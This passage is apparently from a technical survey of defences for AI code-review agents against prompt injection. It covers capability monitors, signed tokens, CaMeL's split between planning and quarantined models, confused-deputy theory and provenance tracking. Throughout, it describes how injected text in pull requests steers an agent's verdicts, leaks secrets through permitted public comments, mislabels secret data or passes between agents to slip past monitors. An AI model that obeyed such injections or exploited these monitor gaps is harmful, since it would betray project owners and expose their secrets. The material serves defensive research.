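The leaks occurred because the review comment was both a permitted sink and public. A compromised specialist could put the vulnerability in the comment, and the monitor could not distinguish this from an ordinary review because it does not inspect the text. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can prevent such a leak. When they treated every permitted sink as internal, DelegateGuard had no leaks, so a private repository with trusted readers would be safer.

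The sample workflow is also harder to secure than many real reviews, because it gives the agent a secret and a public place to write. An agent reviewing an open project's code often needs no secrets. If it has none, it can't leak any this way, although the stranger may still influence the verdict.

### Comparison with a static allowlist

The researchers also tried attacks designed to stay within the agent's authority, such as disguising an action's purpose or passing data through shared memory. They compared DelegateGuard with a static allowlist, which permits an action if its destination is on the workflow's list.

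| Test | Static allowlist | DelegateGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Main set of adaptive attacks | 3 of 26 leaked | 3 of 26 leaked |
| Larger set of the same types | 12 of 93 leaked | 9 of 93 leaked |
| Complete workflows under attack | 20% leaked | 20% leaked |
| Actions after cancellation | 5 of 5 allowed | 0 of 5 allowed |
| Ungranted data sent to a permitted place | 5 of 5 allowed | 0 of 5 allowed |

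The allowlist was nearly as good as DelegateGuard at keeping data away from outside addresses. Both defenses leaked data in the same three cases in the main set, all from code review. DelegateGuard was clearly better in the last two rows, where an allowlist has no record of whether the task is still active or which data the agent may send.

Both advantages may matter little for a reviewer. GitHub's job token already expires when the job ends, so a short review leaves less time for a canceled task to continue. The advantage with ungranted data depends on accurate labels. In the intended design, the software that fetches data attaches the labels, and an agent cannot remove them. In the adaptive tests, however, the monitor relied on labels the agent declared, so a compromised agent could describe secret data as unlabeled.

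In these tests, a filter that blocked any output containing the secret prevented all leaks. But it also blocked four of five legitimate actions, because those actions required sending the secret to an approved recipient. In complete workflows, agents with this filter finished only 20% of their legitimate tasks.

### Who writes the first grant

The first grant limits every later one, so an error in it affects the whole chain. In DelegateGuard, a trusted component called the adapter writes the first grant from the user's task, without input from the model. The prototype does this with templates. In a real deployment, Tran-Truong and colleagues would combine the organization's policy, a description of the workflow, labels from the data sources and the user's confirmation.

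They tested eleven versions of the first grant without changing the monitor. A minimal grant let no attacks through. Adding one outside web address for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks through, and the monitor still blocked the other 15, which acted after cancellation. Two versions allowed attacks, and both contained that address. Three others, including one with a wrong label, blocked every legitimate task. Extra labels and greater depth made no difference in these cases, although they might with other attacks.

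GitLost shows the same problem in a deployed product. A capability monitor would have let the same data through if its initial grant had been as broad as that workflow's permissions.

For a simple reviewer, ordinary code can write a narrow initial grant using the pull request identified in GitHub's event record. This is harder when the reviewer may need other repositories or documents, because someone has to decide in advance which ones to allow.

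### Tokens that carry their own limits

DelegateGuard keeps its grants in one table, so every agent depends on the same monitor. Other systems write the limits into signed tokens. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses macaroons, a type of token in which every added restriction changes the signature. An agent with access to both personnel and project data could restrict its token to projects before passing it on. It would compute:

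new signature = HMAC(old signature, new restriction)

HMAC combines a secret key with a message, and here the old signature is the key. The next agent receives only the new signature. It can add more restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove any because it cannot recover the old signature. Agents add restrictions without contacting the token's issuer, whereas OAuth token exchange, an established web standard, needs a network request each time.

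*CAPMAS* also uses a trained model to convert free-form requests into authorization rules. This saves owners work, but it makes permissions depend partly on a model's judgment again.

The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* uses similar signatures but issues each narrower token itself. It is about 160 lines of Python and makes no model calls. In the paper's four scenarios, the broker blocked a confused deputy attack, the reuse of a stolen token, an attempt to gain privileges and a compromised sub-agent. All four attacks succeeded in the default system.

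### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues tokens for individual requests. AgentCap, which appeared in November, works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Each call goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes a call and declares its intent, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine checks the request against the owner's rules.
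3. If the request passes, the engine signs a token for that agent, session, action, resource and intent.
4. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

The policy engine makes seven checks. The agent must not be locked out, and the tool must be in the owner's catalog. The declared intent must be on the tool's list, and the agent must have a high enough trust score. The agent must already hold tokens for any required earlier steps, such as checking the balance before a payment, and must not hold tokens that the policy forbids in combination with the new one. Sensitive arguments must come from an acceptable source.

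The check on intent is weak by itself because the model supplies the intent, and an injected instruction may fit an approved intent. The check on sources is stronger. The owner marks arguments such as a payment's recipient as protected and marks which tool outputs are untrusted. AgentCap refuses a call if a protected value comes only from untrusted text. If the user also mentioned the recipient, the call can proceed.

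A system can combine capabilities with provenance tracking, which records where each value came from. The owners of an AI code reviewer could then require that the pull request number never come from the diff, so that text in the diff could not redirect a comment. They could not apply the same rule to the comment's text, because a useful review has to draw on the untrusted code.

The tokens are short-lived. In the sample banking policy, a payment token allows one call and expires after 30 seconds. An agent may delegate a token within its session, but the new token covers the same action and resource, cannot last longer or allow more calls than the original, and has a smaller delegation depth. DelegateGuard also lets an agent narrow the data and destinations when it delegates, which AgentCap's token rule does not.

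AgentCap lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each refusal or other anomaly. With the default starting score of 0.8, the agent loses write access after the second and all access after the third. This limits an agent that keeps probing the rules, but it also penalizes mistakes. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so one refusal blocks them. The agent would then need 79 normal outcomes to regain that score under the paper's recovery formula.

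### AgentCap's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with native agents, which had no such protection, on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent. The table shows percentages, with the native result first and AgentCap's second.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 |
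| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0 | 75.7 → 75.0 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 62.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0 | 73.0 → 65.4 |

Without attacks, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. It sometimes blocked legitimate calls because a required earlier step was missing or a protected value did not appear in trusted text.

The other baseline was Progent, which has the model generate a policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with AgentCap's 74.9%, and let more attacks through. Its policies often allowed only values the model had predicted. The comparison favors AgentCap in one respect, because its developers wrote their policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks. They froze the policies before the tests and included no rules for particular attacks, but a project's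 owners may not know their agent's future tasks as well.

The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o did so for three reasons. Some only required the agent to write something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent. In others, the policy had left an argument unprotected or had failed to mark a source as untrusted. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for errors before use. It found, for example, that conflicting rules made one customer-service tool unusable, but it does not yet detect unprotected arguments or untrusted sources that the policy fails to mark.

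Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition once with fixed attacks, so the zeros for GPT-5.4 do not show how AgentCap would perform against an attacker who adapts. The tests also included no code review, and both benchmarks omitted most of the attacks that succeeded in GitInject's live jobs.

### CaMeL's two models

CaMeL, a defense from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. Its planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A second, quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.

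In one example, a user wants to send Bob a message, and Bob's email address is in a chat channel. The planning model writes a program that fetches the chat, uses the quarantined model to extract the address and sends the message. The planning model never reads the chat, so an injection in the chat cannot add a step that deletes files, but it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address.

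The wrong address could still do harm, so CaMeL also labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels on the arguments. The policy might block a message to an address taken from untrusted text, or stop private data from being sent to anyone not permitted to read it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities and define them as "tags assigned to each individual value" (quoted in *The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026).

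A CaMeL reviewer could have a plan that fetches the diff, asks the quarantined model for a review and posts the result. A stranger's text could not add a request for a private repository to that plan, but it could still influence the review. If the plan approved any change in which the quarantined model found no serious flaw, the text could also influence the approval. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because untrusted data selects among steps that the plan already contains.

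They also found that the protection can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, one agent read a database that contained an injection, and a coordinating agent inserted the result into its instructions to a third agent. The third agent's planning model treated those instructions as the user's request and added an email that sent private data to the attacker. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the injected text was no longer treated as untrusted when it reached the third agent.

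Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached. The researchers ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. They turned off the policies that check labels, so the experiment tested the separation of plans from data. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests the attacks were not very strong.

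On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agents committed to a plan before seeing the data. This could seriously limit their use in code review, where something in the diff often determines which file a reviewer should open next.

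Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their system can reject a plan that omits a required approval and ask the planning model to repair it before the agent spends time on the earlier steps. The check is conservative about loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

### Miller's objection

Mark Miller, who had argued for object capabilities in *Capability Myths Demolished*, objected to calling CaMeL's labels "capabilities". In *Capabilities and prompt injection*, a discussion thread started by Karp (2025), he wrote in May that they "don't even sound vaguely like ocaps" (object capabilities). He thought they sounded like taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and follows it through a program.

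A program without the right object capability cannot make a request at all. CaMeL instead attaches labels to data. The software that runs the plan still has access to its tools, and a policy determines whether a given piece of data may go into a particular call. DelegateGuard uses both ideas, with grants that give authority to an agent and labels that describe the data.

Miller called his comment a "brief cursory reaction" and said taint tracking could be very valuable against prompt injection, but that it does not provide "the hard guarantees they claim". A model might, by chance, write any program that a malicious programmer could write, including one that gets around the tracking. Preventing this would require complete information-flow control, which tracks every way one value can affect another. In his view, such control would also reject much correct code unless the model had learned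 to write code that passes.

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus*, by Garby, Gordon and Sands, later identified a gap of the kind he had in mind: CaMeL's software misses some indirect influences. Suppose a program sets a value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an untrusted text contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the value can keep its trusted label even though the text determined it. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw. This tracking error does not give the quarantined model any tools, but a policy that relies on the label could allow a call it should refuse.

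### Labels on code hosts

The integrity filter in GitHub's Agentic Workflows already uses labels. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the labels as levels of trust, from merged code down to content from blocked users. Software built to interpret GitHub's data assigns the labels, and a small monitor removes anything below the level the owner chose.

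GitHub Next recommends showing code-review agents only merged content. That keeps injections in open pull requests away from the agent, but it also prevents the agent from reviewing those pull requests.

The system also labels data from private repositories, but it does not yet use those labels to block leaks. GitHub Next says the filter therefore cannot prevent data from passing between repositories, as happened in GitLost. A package listed on pkg.go.dev also provides labels for tool outputs but leaves enforcement to a separate service.

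In May, Microsoft (2026) described an experimental feature called FIDES for its Agent Framework. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, carries the labels through tool calls, and checks a policy before a sensitive tool runs. In Microsoft's example, an agent reads GitHub issues written by strangers, and the policy controls its tools for writing files and posting comments. Microsoft has also described prototypes for GitHub's Copilot command-line agent and for MCP.

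### No published test on a live review job

Nobody appears to have published a test of a capability design on a live code-review workflow. DelegateGuard's code-review agents proposed actions in a simulation, and AgentCap's tests used general benchmarks. The tests of TACIT and ScopeGate did not involve live code review either.

Of the systems in real use, GitHub's Agentic Workflows come closest to capability-based enforcement. GitHub calls their tokens "imported capabilities" and decides which container receives each one. The tokens are not object capabilities, however, because naming a resource is still separate from having permission to use it. GitLost tested only one broadly configured workflow, so it does not show how well a narrowly configured one would work.

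GitInject did not test any capability-based countermeasures, but it could be used to provide that missing evidence. Isbarov and colleagues have released its attacks and 19 workflow configurations, and researchers can change the workflow while keeping the same attacks and checks. For a direct comparison, they would give an AI reviewer one capability to read a pull request and another to comment on it, then run the nine attacks used to test the allowlists and other controls. They would also need to run the five ordinary tasks to measure how much useful reviewing the AI could still do.

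## What capabilities do not prevent

A reviewer with only the capabilities to read a pull request and comment on it cannot reach the project's secrets or post anywhere else, but the stranger's code still influences what the reviewer writes in the comment. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities do not prevent this kind of influence, even in a tiny programming language with little more than assignments, conditions and loops. They also wrote what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks.

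### A definition with two conditions

In their language, each part of a program runs with the authority of one party, and each memory location has an owner. Code may write to a location only if it runs with at least the owner's authority. The attacker can insert any commands into a gap in the program, and these commands run with the attacker's authority. The deputy is a part of the program with more authority than the attacker.

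Let *T* be the set of locations that the attacker wants to change. In a simplified notation, *F*(*c*, *r*) is the final value in location *r* when the whole program runs with the attacker's commands *c* in the gap. *A*(*c*, *r*) is the final value when those commands run alone, without the deputy. All runs start from the same memory contents. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every *c* and every *r* in *T*, at least one of these conditions holds:

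- No control: *F*(*c*′, *r*) = *F*(*c*, *r*) for all commands *c*′.
- Direct write: *A*(*c*″, *r*) = *F*(*c*, *r*) for some commands *c*″.

A result counts as an attack if the attacker can influence it, but only through the deputy. This excludes cases where the location ends up the same whatever the attacker does, and cases where the attacker could have produced the same result by writing to the location directly.

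### The compiler case

Rajani and colleagues first apply the definition to a version of Hardy's compiler. The caller leaves a source program in one location and the destination for the output in another. The compiler, which has the highest authority, compiles the program and writes the result to that destination.

Under ordinary access control, the caller can name the billing file as the destination, and the compiler overwrites it. The caller controls what is written, because a different source program would leave different contents in the file. Since the caller can't write to the file directly, the program is vulnerable to a confused deputy attack.

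In the capability version of the language, the system checks every value a piece of code obtains and stops the program if the value is a capability to write somewhere the code has no authority to write. The caller can't obtain a capability to the billing file, so it can't supply one as the destination. It can supply a capability to one of its own files, but it could have written to that file directly, so the direct-write condition holds.

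### Influence without a name

In the next example, the deputy always writes to a protected location using its own capability. It copies the value from another location, which the attacker can write to, so if the attacker puts 42 there, 42 ends up in the protected location. Capability checks don't prevent this because the attacker never gives the deputy a capability. Rajani and colleagues call this a value attack and compare it to SQL injection through a web server that has access to an important database.

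The attacker may not even need to supply the value. In the example of implicit influence, the deputy writes 41 to the protected location if a setting is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers are in the deputy's own code, but the attacker can choose between them by changing the setting.

In another variant, a powerful capability is already stored where the deputy looks up its destination, and the attacker supplies only the value.

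Rajani and colleagues say that the caller in the compiler case designates the target explicitly, whereas in the other examples the designation is implicit. They also prove that under both access control and capabilities, code can change only the locations it has authority to write. All the attacks satisfy this guarantee because the deputy has the necessary authority.

### Theorem 4

Capabilities do prevent every confused deputy attack in this language if the program meets two further conditions, which Theorem 4 sets out. Call a capability sensitive if it allows writing to a location in *T* that the attacker cannot write directly. The memory must contain no sensitive capabilities at the start, and neither may the code of any trusted part of the program. (The theorem exempts parts that the programmer has deliberately marked, as explained below.)

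In the proof, nobody ever holds a sensitive capability, because the attacker cannot supply one and, under these conditions, the deputy cannot find one in memory or in its own code. The locations that need protection therefore never change, and the attacker has no control over them.

The theorem's conditions thus secure the deputy by preventing it from ever writing to anything that needs protecting from the attacker. Rajani and colleagues call these conditions "extremely strong" and say they make the language "useless for almost all practical purposes". A program that always writes the number 1 to a protected location fails them, although no attacker can influence the write. Hardy's repaired compiler would fail them too, because it holds a capability to the statistics file, which customers cannot write to themselves but influence with every program they compile.

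### Disagreement over the term

Some capability researchers would not call a value attack a confused deputy attack. In *Confused deputy*, a July message to a mailing list, Karp (2026) asked whether anyone had proved that confused deputy vulnerabilities are impossible in a capability system. Karp's definition of the vulnerability requires someone else to designate the resource, but in a value attack the deputy's programmer has already chosen it.

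A deputy that uses capabilities can still be confused. William Leslie gave the example of a deputy that keeps its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one. A code review harness could make this mistake if it served many pull requests, held a capability to each comment thread, and let the model select a thread by number. Injected text could then make the model post a comment to the wrong thread, even though every entry in the table was a proper capability.

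Miller answered that a deputy is safe if it designates things only with object capabilities. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not satisfy, though he thought most of those would not be vulnerable anyway. His argument is about who chooses the target, whereas the 2016 definition also covers who influences the content. A project's owners have to deal with both, whichever definition of "confused deputy" they use.

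### A verdict that must depend on the stranger

In code review, the protected location could be the record of the reviewer's verdict. A stranger cannot write an approval there directly, but the no-control condition would hold only if the reviewer gave the same verdict whatever the stranger submitted. Such a reviewer would be useless, so any useful automatic reviewer of strangers' code fails the definition, however few capabilities it holds.

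An approval is closest to the example of implicit influence. The owners fix the possible verdicts, and the stranger's code helps determine which one the reviewer gives. The owners want some of that influence, since a flaw in the code should lead to an objection. They don't want an instruction in the code to lead to an approval, but the definition treats the two cases alike because the verdict depends on the stranger's text in both. To tell them apart, somebody has to judge the code, which is the task the owners gave to the model.

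GitInject's results fit this analysis. Isbarov and colleagues found that Anthropic's reviewer missed a planted flaw when the attacker's configuration file was present but reported it in a comparison run without the file, so the reviewer could detect the flaw.

Restricting the agent's tools did not stop the attacks on its judgment. Allowing it only to post comments prevented automatic merging, but its reviews were as misleading as before. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that no simple change to the workflow fixes this kind of attack.

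These failures are also hard to notice. Ordinary code can search for the trace left by a stolen token, but a corrupted review may contain nothing unusual. The researchers could recognize one because they had planted the flaw themselves, but a project's owners do not know in advance which flaws a review should mention.

### Leaks through a permitted comment

A comment can also cause harm by revealing a secret. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a limit on how well their capability monitor, DelegateGuard, can prevent this. They show in Proposition 1 that if any monitor ignores the content and length of messages and lets an agent use a sink that outsiders can see, the agent can send any secret through that sink.

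The proof compares two messages. Let *m* be a harmless review comment and *m*′ a comment that contains a secret. The same agent sends both to the same place, for the same declared purpose and with the same data labels. If *D* is the monitor's rule, then:

allow(*m*) = *D*(holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink, lineage) = allow(*m*′)

An AI code reviewer needs permission to post comments. If a monitor checks only the chain of grants behind the agent's authority, it will allow a comment that contains a secret as well as an ordinary review comment, because both use the same permission. Anyone who can see the comment can then read the secret.

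Allowlists of destinations share this limit with capabilities, as do labels that stay the same whether or not the message contains a secret. In tests on three other workflows with publicly visible sinks, 36 of 84 attacks leaked data despite DelegateGuard. Tran-Truong and colleagues also connected the monitor to agents built with LangGraph and running on four models. The share of attacks that leaked data ranged from 11% with Qwen2.5-7B to 20% with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, and the data always leaked through the code-review comment.

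The proof depends on the two messages having the same labels. Trusted software could instead label everything an agent writes after reading a secret, and the monitor could keep all of it out of public comments. This would stop the leak, but it would also block every harmless comment the agent writes afterward. Giving the secret to a different agent that cannot post publicly would be simpler.

### A reviewer without secrets

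Proposition 1 matters much less for a reviewer that has only public code and no credentials. It matters again when the reviewer gets extra context, such as another private repository, internal documents or confidential review criteria.

A reviewer's own findings can also be sensitive. While checking how a proposed change fits with the existing code, the reviewer may discover a serious vulnerability in software that people already use. A public comment would tell attackers about the flaw before the owners could fix it. Owners who want the reviewer to look beyond the diff may therefore want it to report flaws in existing code privately.

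Limiting the reviewer's output to a fixed set of verdicts would nearly eliminate leaks. A choice among three verdicts conveys at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, far less than a password. But this limit would not make the verdict more reliable, because an attacker needs to influence only that one choice. It would also remove the explanations that help developers fix the code.

### Provenance tracking

Rajani and colleagues propose provenance tracking as an alternative to capabilities. Each value carries a label that is no higher than the authority of any party whose data went into it. Before code writes to a location *r*, the system checks:

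label(destination) ⊓ label(value) ≥ owner(*r*)

The operator ⊓ gives the lower of two labels or, if neither ranks above the other, the highest label below both. In the value attack, the copied number has the attacker's low label, so the system blocks the write to the protected location.

This check misses implicit influence, because the numbers 41 and 42 come from the deputy's own code and have high labels. Full provenance tracking adds a label for the path that the program took to reach the current command:

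label(destination) ⊓ label(value) ⊓ label(path) ≥ owner(*r*)

When the program makes a choice based on the attacker's setting, the path's label drops and stays low until that choice no longer affects which commands run. While the label is low, the system refuses to write either number. The table shows what happens to each attack.

| Attack | Access control | Capabilities | Provenance of values only | Full provenance |
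|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caller names the billing file | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The attacker supplies the value | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |
| The attacker chooses between fixed values | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped |
| The attacker uses a capability already in memory | Succeeds | Succeeds | Stopped | Stopped |

Theorem 6 states that full provenance tracking prevents all confused deputy attacks "unconditionally". *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) points out that this applies only within the paper's small language. Values in that language move only through assignments and conditions, so the system can observe every influence.

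Full tracking also stops harmless programs. It requires that less trusted data never influence more trusted data, which is a stricter property than freedom from confused deputy attacks. For example, it stops a program that chooses between two numbers based on a less trusted setting, even if no attacker is present. Miller had raised this objection to strict information-flow rules in the thread about CaMeL that Karp started. A reviewer's verdict has to depend on less trusted code, so full tracking would block every verdict, good or bad, unless the owners made an exception.

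### Tracking influence through a language model

A language model makes untrusted data harder to track. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that conventional tools follow data through memory and program branches, while a model may rewrite untrusted text, summarize it or let it affect a later choice of tool. The paper presents NeuroTaint, an auditor that tries to reconstruct such influences. Because it works offline, it could help owners investigate a suspicious approval but would not block one as it happened.

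Other methods act while the agent runs. Some replace untrusted data with variables, and others run the agent several times to see how its behavior changes. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that these methods add substantial running time. Another survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), describes Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call. Untrusted sources always influence a reviewer's verdict, so the owners can't use this tracking to decide whether to trust a particular review.

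### Endorsing some influence

Full tracking needs an exception, called endorsement, for parts of a program that deliberately act on data from a less trusted party. The programmer marks these parts, and the definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks excludes them. Everything between the marked parts must still be free from such attacks.

Rajani and colleagues illustrate this with the compiler's bill. A customer should be able to influence the bill, since a longer program may cost more to compile, but should not be able to write an arbitrary amount. The programmer therefore endorses the code that calculates the bill but not the code that writes the compiled output, so the attack on the billing file still counts as an attack under the definition.

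Under this definition, a programmer can endorse an influence without showing that it is limited. A person can read the compiler's billing formula and confirm that it produces only legitimate amounts. If a project endorses a model's verdict, there is no such formula to read, and the tests with injected instructions show that the verdict can be wrong.

Two later approaches leave owners with the same decision. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026) defines the attack as a call to a trusted function from a context less trusted than the function allows, and proves that programs that pass its type checks contain no such calls. They could require a trusted context for the function that records approvals, but a reviewer influenced by a stranger's code could then call it only if the owners lowered the requirement.

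Gallo follows authority through chains of cause and effect. If an ordinary event *e* has two causes, *p* and *q*, its authority *C*(*e*) must satisfy:

*C*(*e*) ⊆ *C*(*p*) ∩ *C*(*q*)

The owners' workflow and the stranger's pull request both help cause an automatic approval. The pull request carries no authority to approve anything, so the approval cannot be an ordinary event, and the owners have to authorize the combination explicitly. Gallo's proof that confused deputy attacks are impossible covers only ordinary events, so it does not show whether that authorization is wise.

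Owners can still choose to endorse a less dangerous influence. If a change needs both a maintainer's approval and a review without objections, text that silences the reviewer still leaves the maintainer to approve the change. If the reviewer's approval can replace the maintainer's, the same text can get the change merged. Requiring both is safer only if the maintainer examines the code as carefully as they would without the AI reviewer, and a reassuring comment can make that less likely.

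### Content checks and human approval

For leaks through public comments, Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend adding to the capability monitor a check on the content of each message and declassification, a deliberate decision by a trusted party to release labeled data. They leave building this combination to later work.

The content filter in their tests stopped every leak but also blocked most legitimate actions. Its task was easier than a real filter's would be, because it only had to detect a known marker that the researchers had planted in the secret. A credential may have a recognizable form, but a description of an unpublished vulnerability does not and may look just like an ordinary review comment. A filter also cannot detect a missing objection by searching the comment. It would have to review the code itself, and if it used a model to do so, the stranger's text could influence that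 model too.

People can intervene before the agent runs or before anyone merges the change. Requiring approval for each run may keep out an obviously hostile pull request, but it does not guarantee that the review that follows can be trusted.

Isbarov and colleagues say that, because of the remaining risk, projects that have to accept outside contributions need either a person to review changes the AI has approved or an agent that can only advise. The person has to read the code itself, because a corrupted review may leave out what they need to know. This uses up much of the time that the automatic review saved.

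A project could save reviewers' time by requiring a full human review only for sensitive code, such as code that handles passwords or publishes releases. An ordinary program should select those changes, for example by the files they touch. If the model selected them, a stranger's text could influence that choice too.
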